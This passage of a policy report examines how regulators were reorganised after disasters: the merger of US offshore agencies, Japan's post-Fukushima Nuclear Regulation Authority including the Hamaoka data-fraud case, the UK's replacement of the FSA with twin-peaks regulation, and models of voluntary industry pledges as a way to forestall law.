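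The new agency's workload and staffing are a more immediate concern. Schuler (2026) noted in *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* that Congress had recently required 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet over the coming decades. The agency also has to set up and police deep-sea mining. BOEM and BSEE together employed 1,500 people under President Biden but about 1,000 in 2026, and the administration has proposed cutting that to 874, according to Saving Seafood (2026). If this reorganization takes up as much of managers' attention as BSEE's did, the agency will have fewer people to keep inspections and investigations going in the meantime.

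Two days before Burgum signed the order, Heinrich, Huffman and two other Democrats asked GAO to investigate the merger (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). The new agency was still operating in November, when it auctioned two deep-sea mining leases near American Samoa. *Trump administration auctions deep-sea mining leases near American Samoa* (AP, 2026) describes three lawsuits against the sale. They concern environmental review and the government's authority over the waters, not the merger.

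Burgum gave the agency's director nine months, until April 2027, to settle its structure, including who has authority over safety and environmental enforcement. A report on its inspection program is due by July 2027.

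## Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority after Fukushima

The 2012 law that replaced Japan's nuclear regulator gave the new body stronger legal powers as well as more independence, unlike the orders that split and remerged the US offshore regulator. This makes it hard to tell whether the powers or the independence had more effect.

### The regulator inside the industry ministry

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The plant's safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between regulating the industry and promoting it. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission checked NISA's decisions but could only advise.

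The Diet, Japan's parliament, needed a law to create an investigation that the government did not control. The government's inquiry, ICANPS, dates that law to September 30, 2011. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* describes the ten-member body as the first independent commission the Diet had chartered. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan, chaired it. The other members included a seismologist, a former chief prosecutor and a business leader from Okuma, one of the towns beside the plant.

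The commission called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". It found that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami above the plant's ground level could cut off all its electricity. NISA had asked operators that year to recheck their earthquake defenses, but it let TEPCO put off its final report until 2016. American officials had also told NISA about measures they required after September 11 to keep a reactor cool if fire or an explosion destroyed much of the plant. NISA did not tell the operators about these measures, which the commission thought might have prevented the accident. The commission concluded that the companies, which knew far more than NISA did, had in effect captured their regulator.

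Kurokawa also blamed Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority, and wrote that other Japanese people in those positions might well have done the same. If he was right, moving the regulator out of METI would change little. But the commission's detailed findings mostly concern things a law can change, such as who employs the inspectors and whether a company can ignore them.

The Diet passed the law creating the new regulator on June 20, 2012, about two weeks before the commission delivered its report, so the report can't have led to the law, although the commission's public hearings may have added to the pressure for one. Much of the new regulator's independence came from the opposition parties. The government had proposed an ordinary agency under the Environment Ministry, but the opposition, which could block bills in the upper house, insisted on an independent commission.

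### The 2012 law

Regulatory independence means that a regulator has legal and financial protection from the industry it oversees and from the ministry that promotes that industry. The Diet tried to provide this protection in the act that established the Nuclear Regulation Authority (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012, English text).

The act made the authority an external organ of the Environment Ministry under Article 3 of Japan's law on government organization. Such a body can issue its own regulations and makes its own decisions, so the environment minister can't overrule the authority on whether a reactor is safe.

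A chairman and four commissioners run the authority and decide by majority vote. The prime minister appoints all five for renewable five-year terms with the consent of both houses of the Diet. The prime minister can dismiss a member for incapacity or misconduct, but only after hearing the authority's opinion and obtaining the consent of both houses. A member who becomes bankrupt, receives a prison sentence or takes a job in the nuclear industry must leave office.

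The ban on industry ties covers people who currently work for a nuclear operator or an industry association, but not those who used to. The government that appointed the first commissioners followed a guideline that also excluded anyone who had recently worked for the industry. The next government dropped that guideline and in 2014 appointed a nuclear engineer who had received industry money within the previous few years.

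Supplementary provisions of the act introduced a "no-return rule" that bars the authority's staff from transferring to government offices that promote nuclear power. The rule is meant to keep officials who expect to return to such an office from regulating leniently. The Diet allowed exceptions for the first five years because most of the original staff came from NISA and needed somewhere to go if the new job did not suit them.

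After an accident, the authority can enter sites, question people and impound evidence. Anyone who lies to its investigators risks a fine of up to 300,000 yen (roughly $2,000), which is too small to worry a power company. The authority's main leverage is its power to keep a reactor shut, which comes from amendments to Japan's reactor regulation law that the Diet passed as part of the same act.

### The 2013 standards and backfitting

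The authority's new safety standards took effect on July 8, 2013. They required operators to reassess the largest earthquake and tsunami each site might face, and barred important safety equipment from standing over an active fault. Operators also had to prepare for severe accidents, in which the normal safety systems fail and the fuel overheats, with measures such as extra pumps, power supplies, and ways to release pressure from the reactor building's containment. Before 2011, these preparations had been voluntary, so the standards codified and greatly expanded what some companies were already doing.

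Under the old law, a licensed plant generally had to meet only the standards in force when it was licensed. NISA could ask the operator to improve the plant but had little power to require it. The amended law requires existing plants to meet new standards too, a practice called backfitting, and lets the authority stop a reactor that doesn't comply.

The authority decides how long operators have to comply and has usually been patient. In 2019 it ordered Kansai Electric Power to prepare three plants for more volcanic ash than the company had planned for, after new research on past eruptions of Mount Daisen. It allowed the reactors to keep running in the meantime because it did not consider an eruption imminent.

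### What the reviews produced

An operator that wants to restart a reactor must get the authority's approval for the basic design and then for a detailed construction plan, and must pass inspections before commercial operation. By custom, the operator also needs the prefectural governor's consent.

By the end of 2025, operators had applied for reviews of 27 reactors, including two under construction. The authority had approved the basic design of 18 and refused one. In January 2026, TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 became the 15th reactor to restart, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026). Not all 15 run at once. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports that, by the authority's count in September, 11 reactors were operating, out of the 54 Japan had before the accident.

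| Reactor | Applied | Basic design approved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai 1 | July 2013 | September 2014 | Restarted August 2015 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | September 2013 | December 2017 | Restarted January 2026 |
| Onagawa 2 | December 2013 | February 2020 | Restarted October 2024 |
| Tomari 3 | July 2013 | July 2025 | Restart expected in 2027 |
| Tsuruga 2 | November 2015 | Refused November 2024 | Shut |
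| Hamaoka 4 | February 2014 | Never | Operator withdrew in 2026 |

When the standards took effect, officials expected a review to take about six months. The review of Sendai 1 took 14 months, and the review of Tomari 3 took 12 years. Critics in the industry blame the authority for having too few reviewers and for asking new questions late in the process. But in many of the longest reviews, the operator first submitted poor evidence about earthquake faults or tsunami heights. To decide faster, the authority would have had to accept that evidence or refuse the application.

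The authority is responsible for only part of the delay in restarting reactors. It approved the basic design of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in 2017, but the governor did not consent to a restart until November 2025. For more than two of those years, the authority barred TEPCO from operating the plant because of security failures, including a worker's use of a colleague's identity card to enter the control room.

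By 2020 the companies' own estimates of upgrade costs totaled more than 5 trillion yen, then nearly $50 billion. Operators have retired 11 reactors since the accident, not counting the ten at TEPCO's two Fukushima plants. Most of the 11 were small or close to 40 years old, and their owners did not expect to earn back the cost of upgrading them.

Delaying a restart is also expensive. Kim reported in *Japan regulator to pause Chubu Electric nuclear power plant review pending report* that Chubu Electric Power expected restarting its Hamaoka plant to save about 260 billion yen a year on purchased power.

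### Refusing Tsuruga 2

Most of the authority's demands cost companies money but left them able to restart their reactors. At Tsuruga 2, on the Sea of Japan coast, the authority had to decide whether a company could use its reactor at all.

The Japan Atomic Power Company had to show that no active fault ran beneath the reactor building. In 2020 the authority's reviewers noticed that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples from its boreholes in a later version of the same document. They suspended the review, resumed it, suspended it again over further errors and then told the company to resubmit that part of its application. In November 2024 the authority refused permission, its first refusal under the 2013 standards. It found that the company had shown neither that a fault near the reactor was inactive nor that it stopped short of the reactor.

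The company thus bore the burden of proving that the site was safe. The loss was large because the company's only other operable reactor, Tokai 2, was also idle. The company said it would reapply, so the refusal may not be final, but reinforcement would not make the site acceptable if the fault is active.

### Deadlines for anti-terrorism facilities

The 2013 standards also required each plant to have a backup facility from which staff could cool a reactor if terrorists crashed an aircraft into it or destroyed the main control room. The authority has treated these facilities as an additional layer of protection, so reactors could restart before the facilities were ready.

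The original deadline for building counterterrorism facilities at reactors was five years after the standards took effect. Takeshi Sakagami, a member of a citizens' group that monitors the authority, describes the later changes in a presentation, *「テロ対策施設」猶予期間* (Sakagami 2026). In 2017 the authority began counting the five years from the date it approved a reactor's construction plan, because its reviews were taking longer than expected. In 2019 the companies asked for more time, saying that construction had proved larger and harder than they had foreseen. The authority refused, saying that no disaster or economic change had caused the delay and that backfitting would become impossible if deadlines kept slipping.

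The authority then enforced the rule. In March 2020 Kyushu Electric Power shut down Sendai 1, which had been running normally, because the reactor's anti-terror facility was unfinished. Several other reactors stopped for the same reason. Aliyeva reported in *Japan extends deadline for nuclear anti-terror facilities* that only one of 12 reactors had met the original deadline.

In 2025 the companies asked for three more years at every plant. The environmental group FoE Japan says the authority rejected the request on February 18, 2026, again because the causes were not outside the companies' control. But on April 1 it approved a plan to start the five-year period later, when a reactor begins commercial operation. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026) received 152 public comments on the change, and its secretariat submitted the final rule for a decision on August 26.

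Onagawa 2 gets almost exactly the extension the authority had refused. Tohoku Electric Power's *Revision of Completion Schedules for Construction of the Specialized Safety Facility* shows that the company would have missed its deadline of December 22, 2026, by about 20 months. Because the reactor returned to commercial operation in December 2024, the new deadline falls in December 2029.

Starting the five-year period later is defensible because idle reactors are less dangerous than running ones, and some used up much of their five years while idle. But Onagawa 2 was already running when the authority changed the rule, so it gained more time to operate without the protection. FoE Japan also argues that the portable equipment operators would rely on in the meantime is a poor replacement because workers have to move and connect it during an emergency.

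The deadline still has some force. The change does not help reactors that had already missed their deadlines, such as Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7, as the industry association JAIF explains. That reactor is ready to run but remains shut, and in November TEPCO said its antiterrorism facility would take more than a year longer than planned (Jiji Press, *TEPCO Delays Antiterror Facility Completion at Niigata N-Plant*). Unit 6 must stop if its own facility isn't finished by April 2031. In early 2025 TEPCO had scheduled completion for September 2031, after even the extended deadline (The Japan Times, 2025).

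### The Hamaoka data

The most serious recent evidence against the authority's reviews comes from Hamaoka, a coastal plant in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Chubu Electric had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might experience, which engineers use to decide how strong the plant must be. The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026) notes that the authority broadly approved the estimate in September 2023, after more than nine years of review.

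The company had told the authority that it simulated 20 sets of seismic waves under different assumptions, then used the one closest to the average. Its staff had actually chosen the wave they wanted, then picked 19 others to make it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Outside lawyers appointed by the company found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments.

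A reviewer who checked the 20 waves would have found that the chosen one was close to their average. The evidence of fraud was in the simulations the company had discarded, which the authority did not see. At Tsuruga the reviewers could compare two versions of a document, but at Hamaoka they would have needed the company's working files or their own simulations to detect the fraud.

The manipulation began by about 2012, the year the authority opened. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that employees raised concerns inside Chubu in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed them. In February 2025 a whistleblower went to the authority instead. The Japan News' *Japan's Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026) reports that the authority's staff interviewed the whistleblower and questioned the company,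 which admitted the misconduct in December. The authority suspended the review, ordered a full report and inspected the company's premises. In July 2026 it announced that Chubu had tried to cover up evidence after the investigation began.

Chubu's president and chairman resigned in September, and the company withdrew its applications for both reactors. The lawyers did not link either man directly to the manipulation, but found that top managers had harshly reprimanded the staff responsible for the review because it was taking so long. A slow review can therefore give a company a stronger motive to cheat. This is a better argument for adding reviewers and giving them better access to raw data than for accepting a company's figures sooner.

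In November METI, not the authority, ordered Chubu to improve its management, The Straits Times reported in *Japan nuclear plant operator Chubu Electric ordered to improve operations*. The ministry still supervises the power companies as businesses. Chubu submitted its plan on November 26 and asked the former chairman, who was president during the misconduct, to return half of six months' pay, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

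### Evacuation plans

The authority writes national guidelines for nuclear emergencies, but it approves reactors without judging whether people near the plant could evacuate. Prefectures and municipalities write the evacuation plans, with help from the Cabinet Office. In the United States, the nuclear regulator considers emergency plans when it licenses a reactor.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority can approve a reactor's design even when nearby residents have no workable way to evacuate. In 2018 it approved the design of Tokai 2, which had more than 900,000 people living within 30 kilometers. A court in Mito barred the reactor from operating in 2021 because local evacuation plans were inadequate. The authority approved the basic design of Tomari 3 in 2025. A drill at Tomari in November 2026 was expected to involve about 8,500 residents and include exercises at the plant itself for the first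 time in ten years, according to UA.News' *Japan holds drills for an accident at the Tomari nuclear power plant*.

### Separating the organization from its powers

Backfitting, the requirement that existing reactors meet new standards, probably explains most of the physical changes at Japan's plants. When NISA asked for new earthquake checks in 2006, TEPCO could postpone them and keep generating electricity. After 2013, a company that postponed them could not run its reactor. An agency inside METI could have required the same pumps and seawalls if the Diet had given it the same power, though it might not have wanted to use that power. The authority also had an advantage because nearly all the reactors were already idle when the standards took effect, and keeping a reactor shut is politically easier than shutting down a running one.

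The new organization mattered more where the law left room for judgment. A ministry responsible for the electricity supply would have had good reason to give Tsuruga 2 another chance, or to extend the deadline when operators wanted more time in 2019. The authority did neither. But it relaxed the deadline in 2026, with the same legal independence, under a government eager to restart reactors. Independence therefore doesn't guarantee that a regulator will impose losses.

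The new authority also compares well with the old regulator in its treatment of whistleblowers. In 2000 a former contractor told METI's predecessor that TEPCO had concealed damage at its reactors. Officials gave the company information that identified him, and the public didn't learn of the scandal until two years later. The new authority obtained an admission from Chubu in ten months. A whistleblower protection law, which the Diet passed in 2004 partly in response to the TEPCO case, deserves some of the credit.

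The no-return rule has been less effective at separating the authority from METI. By July 2022, officials who had begun their careers at the ministry held the top three posts in the authority's secretariat. That year, members of the secretariat met privately with METI officials to discuss reactor operating limits before the commissioners took up the subject.

The 2012 amendments had limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20 years if the authority approved. In 2023 the Diet moved this limit into the electricity business law, which METI administers, and allowed operators to exclude time that a reactor spent shut for reasons such as a safety review. A reactor shut for ten years for such reasons could therefore run until it was 70, though the authority still has to approve each aging reactor at least every ten years. The authority's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka,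 considered the limit a matter of energy policy, and the authority endorsed the new system by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, said that no new scientific finding justified the change and that it did not make reactors safer.

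## Replacing the UK Financial Services Authority after 2008

Parliament replaced the Financial Services Authority (FSA) by statute after the financial crisis, much as Japan's Diet replaced that country's nuclear regulator. But most of Britain's stronger rules for banks came from other laws or from international agreements, and some took effect before the FSA closed. The reorganization's own effect is therefore easier to identify than in Japan.

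### The tripartite system

The Bank of England supervised Britain's banks until 1998. In May 1997 Gordon Brown, the new Labour chancellor, gave the Bank control of interest rates and announced that it would lose bank supervision. *The Bank of England Act* (Rodgers, 1998) describes the law that moved this work to the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The FSA also came to regulate insurers, stockbrokers and financial advisers. It handled both prudential supervision, which checks whether a firm is sound enough to survive, and conduct supervision, which checks how the firm treats its customers and behaves in markets.

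The Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority (FSA) divided responsibility for financial stability under an arrangement known as the tripartite system. Under their *Memorandum of Understanding* (2006), the FSA supervised individual firms, while the Bank kept "a broad overview of the system as a whole". The Treasury was responsible for legislation and stayed out of daily operations, but only the chancellor could authorize an emergency rescue. Officials from all three met monthly. The Bank could warn of a danger to many banks at once, but it couldn't order any of them to hold more capital. The Bank's announcement of the updated memorandum, *Memorandum of Understanding for Financial Stability* (2006), described the framework as "robust and effective".

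Eighteen months later Northern Rock, a mortgage lender based in Newcastle, ran short of the market borrowing that funded most of its loans. On the evening of September 13, 2007, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank for emergency support. The authorities settled the terms overnight and announced them at seven the next morning, according to the Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*, published in January 2008. Customers formed long lines outside branches that day. The deposit insurance scheme fully covered only the first £2,000 of savings and 90% of the next £33,000, so people with larger savings had good reason to withdraw them. It was Britain's first bank run since Victorian times, and it stopped only after the government guaranteed the deposits.

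The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which had members from all the main parties, thought the authorities should have arranged and announced the support within hours, not days. Officials had not planned how to announce a guarantee, and the tripartite system had no clear leader. Britain also had no special procedure for closing a failed bank while keeping its customers' deposits available. In February 2008 the government nationalized Northern Rock. According to the National Audit Office's *The Nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), the plan for repaying the emergency support relied mainly on encouraging customers to pay off their mortgages early.

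### What the FSA found wrong with its own supervision

The FSA's internal auditors reviewed its supervision of Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007. Moore (2008) reported in *The blame game* that supervisors had held eight regular meetings with the bank in that time: none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Five of the eight took place on a single day and two were by telephone. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings over the same months of 2007. Northern Rock was also the only bank or insurer in the FSA's "high impact" category without a plan for reducing its risks.

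Until June 2006 the department supervising Northern Rock dealt mainly with insurance companies. Internal reorganizations then moved the bank twice, so three department heads were responsible for it in less than three years. According to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008), an FSA panel decided in early 2006 that the bank needed only the lightest supervision and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three. The panel may not have realized how unusual the bank's funding was, because supervisors did not have to give it any developed financial analysis.

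The Financial Services Authority published a summary of the audit in March 2008 and blamed poor execution. Its board still supported the agency's regulatory philosophy and argued that acceptable supervision would not necessarily have saved the bank.

The FSA's view had changed by December 2011, when it reported on the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), which had collapsed in October 2008 and received £45.5 billion from the government. *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) concluded that supervisors had mostly done what the FSA expected of them, but that its whole approach was flawed. The FSA had only six people supervising RBS in August 2007. It gave low priority to liquidity, a bank's ability to meet its payments as they fall due, and in 2004 it shelved work on new liquidity rules. It also relied heavily on assurances from managers, and rewarded firms that cooperated and had good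 internal controls with lighter supervision.

In 2007 RBS led the takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO after receiving information that amounted to "two lever arch folders and a CD". Supervisors did not examine in enough detail how the deal was likely to affect RBS's capital and liquidity. The law did not require RBS to get the FSA's approval for it.

The FSA attributed some of its leniency to political demands for "light touch" regulation. It had an interest in sharing the blame with ministers, but it also had evidence from before the crisis. In June 2005 its chairman, Callum McCarthy, assured Prime Minister Tony Blair in a letter that the FSA used only a fraction of the resources American regulators devoted to banks of similar size and importance.

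A reorganization would not necessarily stop a new agency from neglecting a bank as the old one did, but it could fix the structural problem that the RBS reviewers also found at the FSA. The same teams handled prudential and conduct work, so a campaign called "Treating Customers Fairly" could divert attention from whether the bank was likely to fail.

### Twin peaks

In a "twin peaks" system, one authority supervises the soundness of financial firms and another supervises their conduct. Michael Taylor, a former Bank of England official, proposed the idea under that name in 1995, and Australia adopted it in 1998. George Osborne, the Conservative chancellor, announced a British version in June 2010, a month after taking office. Parliament passed the Financial Services Act in December 2012, and the new arrangement began on April 1, 2013.

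The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, took over supervising the soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) became responsible for conduct throughout the industry. It also supervises the soundness of thousands of smaller firms, so the two functions are not completely separate.

The act also gave legal powers to a third body, the Financial Policy Committee, which had existed in interim form since 2011. The committee sits within the Bank and looks for risks that build up across the financial system. It can make recommendations to the PRA and FCA and give them orders on certain matters. For example, it can require banks to build up extra capital while lending is growing fast.

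Ministers kept control of public money. ForexLive reported in January 2012 that the Bank had agreed to let the Treasury take charge in a crisis. Part 4 of the act, *Collaboration between Treasury and Bank of England, FCA or PRA*, also wrote the practice of agreeing memorandums into law by requiring the authorities to keep them up to date. The current crisis agreement is the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and HM Treasury. It has separate sections on risks to public funds and the Treasury's power to direct the Bank.

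The PRA would now require a bank like Northern Rock to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. If many lenders depended on the same kind of borrowing, the Financial Policy Committee could press for tighter rules. If the bank still got into trouble, the PRA would decide whether it was failing, and the Bank of England would choose whether to sell it, run it temporarily, make its investors absorb the losses or let it close. Deposit insurance now covers savings in full up to £120,000, which gives most customers less reason to line up to withdraw their money. The chancellor would still have to approve any use of taxpayers' money.

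In March 2023, as Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in the United States, the Bank of England announced on a Friday evening that it intended to put the bank's British subsidiary into insolvency. But on Monday morning it sold the subsidiary to HSBC for £1, and customers kept access to all their deposits. This went much better than the weekend of the run on Northern Rock in 2007, but the subsidiary was a small bank with a willing buyer. The power to force the sale also came from the Banking Act 2009, which Parliament passed while the FSA was still supervising banks.

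### Stronger rules from other sources

Parliament and the regulators changed several other things about British banking between 2008 and 2019.

| Reform | Source | When it began | Did it require splitting the FSA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers to sell or close a failing bank | Banking Act 2009 | February 2009 | No |
| Higher capital and liquidity requirements | FSA rules, then the international Basel III agreement | From 2008, in stages | No |
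| Separate prudential and conduct regulators | Financial Services Act 2012 | April 2013 | Yes |
| Committee with powers over system-wide risk | Financial Services Act 2012 | April 2013 | No |
| Personal accountability for senior managers | Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 | March 2016 | No |
| Ring-fencing | Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 | January 2019 | No |

Ring-fencing requires the largest banks to put ordinary deposits into a legally separate company, so that losses in investment banking are less likely to reach those deposits.

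The rules on senior managers address a problem the FSA had faced at RBS. The FSA's lawyers decided that they could not win a case against any individual, because the law required strong evidence of personal culpability and many of the bank's bad decisions had looked reasonable at the time. Johnny Cameron, who had run the investment bank, agreed not to take another full-time job in finance, but admitted no breach. Each senior manager must now have a written statement of responsibilities. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, regulators can penalize that person, but only if they prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

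Capital requirements probably made the largest difference to whether a bank could survive heavy losses. Capital is the money that shareholders, not depositors or lenders, stand to lose. The main measure is the common equity tier 1 ratio:

capital ratio = common equity tier 1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Risk weighting counts a larger share of a risky loan's value than of a safe loan's. The Financial Services Authority estimated that RBS's ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets at the end of 2007 would have been about 2% under the Basel III definitions. The same group, now called NatWest, reported 13.6% at the end of 2024, so it could lose £13.60 for every £100 of risk-weighted assets before using up this capital. Under Basel III, the largest banks need a ratio of at least 9.5% in normal times to pay dividends freely.

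These figures show that the bank can absorb much larger losses, but not that the PRA caused the improvement. The 2007 figure is also a later reconstruction, and RBS might have behaved differently under the stricter definitions. Regulators from many countries agreed on Basel III in 2010 and applied it under many regulatory structures. The FSA calculated that the new standards would have stopped RBS from bidding for ABN AMRO, whichever agency had enforced them. RBS's liquidity was just as weak, and in August 2008 it held between 18% and 32% of the liquid assets the later rule would have required.

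The new structure may explain some of the increase in capital. In March 2013, days before it gained its legal powers, the Financial Policy Committee announced that the major banks were about £25 billion short of the capital they needed. The PRA put the gap at £27.1 billion in June, half of it at RBS, and had the banks close it. A committee responsible for the whole system had a clearer reason to add up the shortfall than supervisors who each dealt with one bank. But the FSA had also become more demanding. In April 2008 it pushed RBS to raise £12 billion from shareholders.

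### Was the abolition cosmetic?

In July 2009 the Labour government proposed turning the tripartite committee into a Council for Financial Stability. The Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009) called the institutional changes "largely cosmetic" and said that rebranding would do little in itself. This criticism did not refer to the later abolition of the FSA.

The 2012 act only partly abolished the FSA, keeping it as a legal entity under a new name, the Financial Conduct Authority. Its bank and insurance supervisors moved to the PRA, but they had already changed how they worked. After the Northern Rock crisis, the FSA created 218 additional posts for supervising large firms and had filled about 90% of them by June 2009. By 2011 it had 23 people supervising RBS. Rod Kent, a former chairman of the mortgage lender Bradford & Bingley, told the committee that from October 2007 his bank was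 often reporting to the FSA daily.

Abolishing the FSA also had a political advantage. Brown had designed the tripartite system, so replacing it let Osborne attribute the crisis partly to his opponents' institutions. In January 2008 the Treasury Committee had advised against dismantling the system. In 2009 the committee still wanted to choose the tools for controlling system-wide risk before deciding who should hold them.

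Adair Turner, the FSA's last chairman, made the best case for the split. He argued that a regulator with both jobs tends to shift its attention to conduct when markets are calm, while the PRA would keep focusing on soundness. The committee had raised a similar concern in 2009, noting that tough supervision had become "fashionable" and that the FSA would need the confidence to make unpopular decisions in the next boom. Turner's argument seems right, but only a long boom can properly test it, and a separate regulator doesn't guarantee that banks stay sound. The Netherlands had a twin peaks system before the crisis, and in 2008 its government still had to nationalize ABN AMRO's Dutch business and support ING, another large bank.

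The case for the Financial Policy Committee is stronger, because it gained a responsibility and powers that no British authority had clearly held before. John Varley, the chief executive of Barclays, told the Treasury Committee that the regulators' main failure had been to miss the risk building up across the whole system, and that someone should have an explicit duty to look for it. But such a committee might have missed it too. Turner recalled that until 2007 economists, including those at the International Monetary Fund, argued that new financial products made the world safer. A committee appointed in 2005 would probably have included people who agreed with them.

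### London Capital & Finance

Conduct supervision changed much less, as the failure of London Capital & Finance showed. The company sold high-interest "mini-bonds" to the public and used the money to make risky loans, many to people connected with it. It entered administration, a form of insolvency, in January 2019. More than 11,000 people had invested about £237 million, according to MoneyAge's *Independent investigation into the FCA's regulation and supervision of LCF published*. The government later repaid many investors 80% of their investment, up to £68,000 each.

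The Treasury approved Elizabeth Gloster, a former appeal court judge, to investigate. Gloster (2020), in *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation*, concluded that the FCA had not supervised the company effectively. Its staff had concentrated on the small part of the business that needed authorization and paid too little attention to the bonds, which were largely outside its rules. But the FCA's authorization of the company reassured many investors. Gloster also found that staff reviewing the company's accounts had too little training to recognize signs of fraud. Northern Rock's supervisors had likewise failed to give the FSA's panels the financial analysis that might have exposed the bank's risks.

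The period Gloster examined ran from April 2014 to January 2019, as the FCA notes, so the failures she found occurred under the new regulator. The case shows that concentrating on conduct did not prevent a serious failure to supervise it, though one company among tens of thousands can't show whether such failures became more or less common. On the same day, the FCA accepted Gloster's nine recommendations and five lessons from a separate review of the Connaught Income Fund, which had collapsed in 2012 under the FSA.

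### Competitiveness returns

The FSA had a legal duty to consider the competitiveness of British finance, and in its report on RBS it partly blamed that duty for the pressure to avoid "unnecessary" regulation. The 2012 act dropped the duty. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 then gave both the PRA and the FCA a secondary objective of helping the economy grow and compete internationally. This objective ranks below their main ones, such as keeping firms sound, but they must try to advance it, whereas the FSA only had to take competitiveness into account.

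In March 2025 the Labour government announced that it would abolish the Payment Systems Regulator, which Parliament had created in 2013, and move most of its work into the FCA. The regulator was already a subsidiary of the FCA, but ministers needed new legislation to complete the merger, which they presented as a way to reduce the burden on business. In July the government also proposed halving the burden of the senior managers rules and promised to reform ring-fencing, from which it had already exempted some smaller banks.

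In December 2025 the Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for the banking system's capital needs from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. This benchmark covers a slightly broader kind of capital than the ratio used for RBS. All the major banks had just passed a severe stress test, which supported the change, and the lower figure is still far above what banks held before the crisis. The PRA has also postponed most of the remaining Basel capital rules until January 2027, to see what American regulators would do. Both bodies made these decisions within the structure that Parliament created to keep prudential regulators cautious.

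## How voluntary industry action lowers demand for law

Companies that expect a new law can try to head it off by restricting themselves first. In March 1995, six of Wall Street's largest securities firms agreed to tighten their controls on selling derivatives, hoping to avoid legal restrictions. A technical director of the trade association for American appliance makers said that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government." Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, used both examples to introduce an economic model of this strategy.

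### What a pledge is worth to an industry

An industry that cares only about its costs will make a pledge if the pledge costs less than it saves in expected regulation. Suppose the chance of a law is p₀ if firms do nothing and p₁ if they make a pledge. The law would cost them C and the pledge costs c. A law that passes supersedes the pledge, so firms never pay for both. The pledge is worth making when

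(1 − p₁) × c < (p₀ − p₁) × C

The left side is the expected cost of the pledge, which firms bear only if no law passes. The right side is the fall in the expected cost of the law.

In a hypothetical example, a law would cost an industry 100 and provide 10 units of safety. A pledge would cost 10, provide 2 units, and cut the chance of the law from 50% to 20%. Without the pledge, the industry's expected cost is 0.5 × 100 = 50 and expected safety is 0.5 × 10 = 5 units. With the pledge, expected cost is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28 and expected safety is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 units. On average, the pledge saves the industry 22 and reduces public safety by 1.4 units, even though the firms keep their promise.

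The pledge would have to provide at least 3.75 units of safety to keep expected safety from falling, since 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3.75 = 5. If there were an even chance that firms would abandon the pledge once the threat of a law had receded, they would have to promise at least 7.5 units.

The same pledge can also improve safety if it has less effect on the chance of a law.

| Invented case | Chance of the law | Industry's expected cost | Expected safety |
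|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 50% | 50 | 5 units |
| Pledge with a large effect on the law | 20% | 28 | 3.6 units |
| Same pledge with a small effect on the law | 40% | 46 | 5.2 units |

If the chance of the law falls only to 40%, both the industry and the public gain. Whether the public gains depends more on how far the pledge reduces the chance of a law than on how efficient the pledge is. In both cases the pledge provides twice as much safety per unit of cost as the law would, yet in one of them the public is worse off.

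### Making a campaign not worth the effort

The example doesn't explain why a pledge would lower the chance of a law. In their 2000 model, Maxwell and colleagues start from the fact that winning a law takes a lot of money and effort. Citizens who want one have to learn about the problem, find one another, agree on what to ask for and out-lobby the companies.

The model has three stages. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens see what the firms have done and decide whether to organize. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a requirement on top of the voluntary cuts. Finally the firms compete in the market under whatever controls they now have. Citizens stay out of politics when

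benefit of the pledge alone ≥ benefit of the pledge plus a law − cost of lobbying − cost of organizing

The firms therefore need to offer only enough that citizens don't find the remaining improvement worth fighting for. If organizing is very hard for citizens, the firms don't have to offer anything. As it gets easier, the pledge has to become more generous, and firms may even promise more than the law would have required because they save their own lobbying costs. But if organizing becomes easy enough, satisfying the citizens may cost more than fighting them, and firms stop volunteering. Maxwell and colleagues doubted that governments should always pay for consumer advocates, because doing so could make organizing easy enough to discourage pledges.

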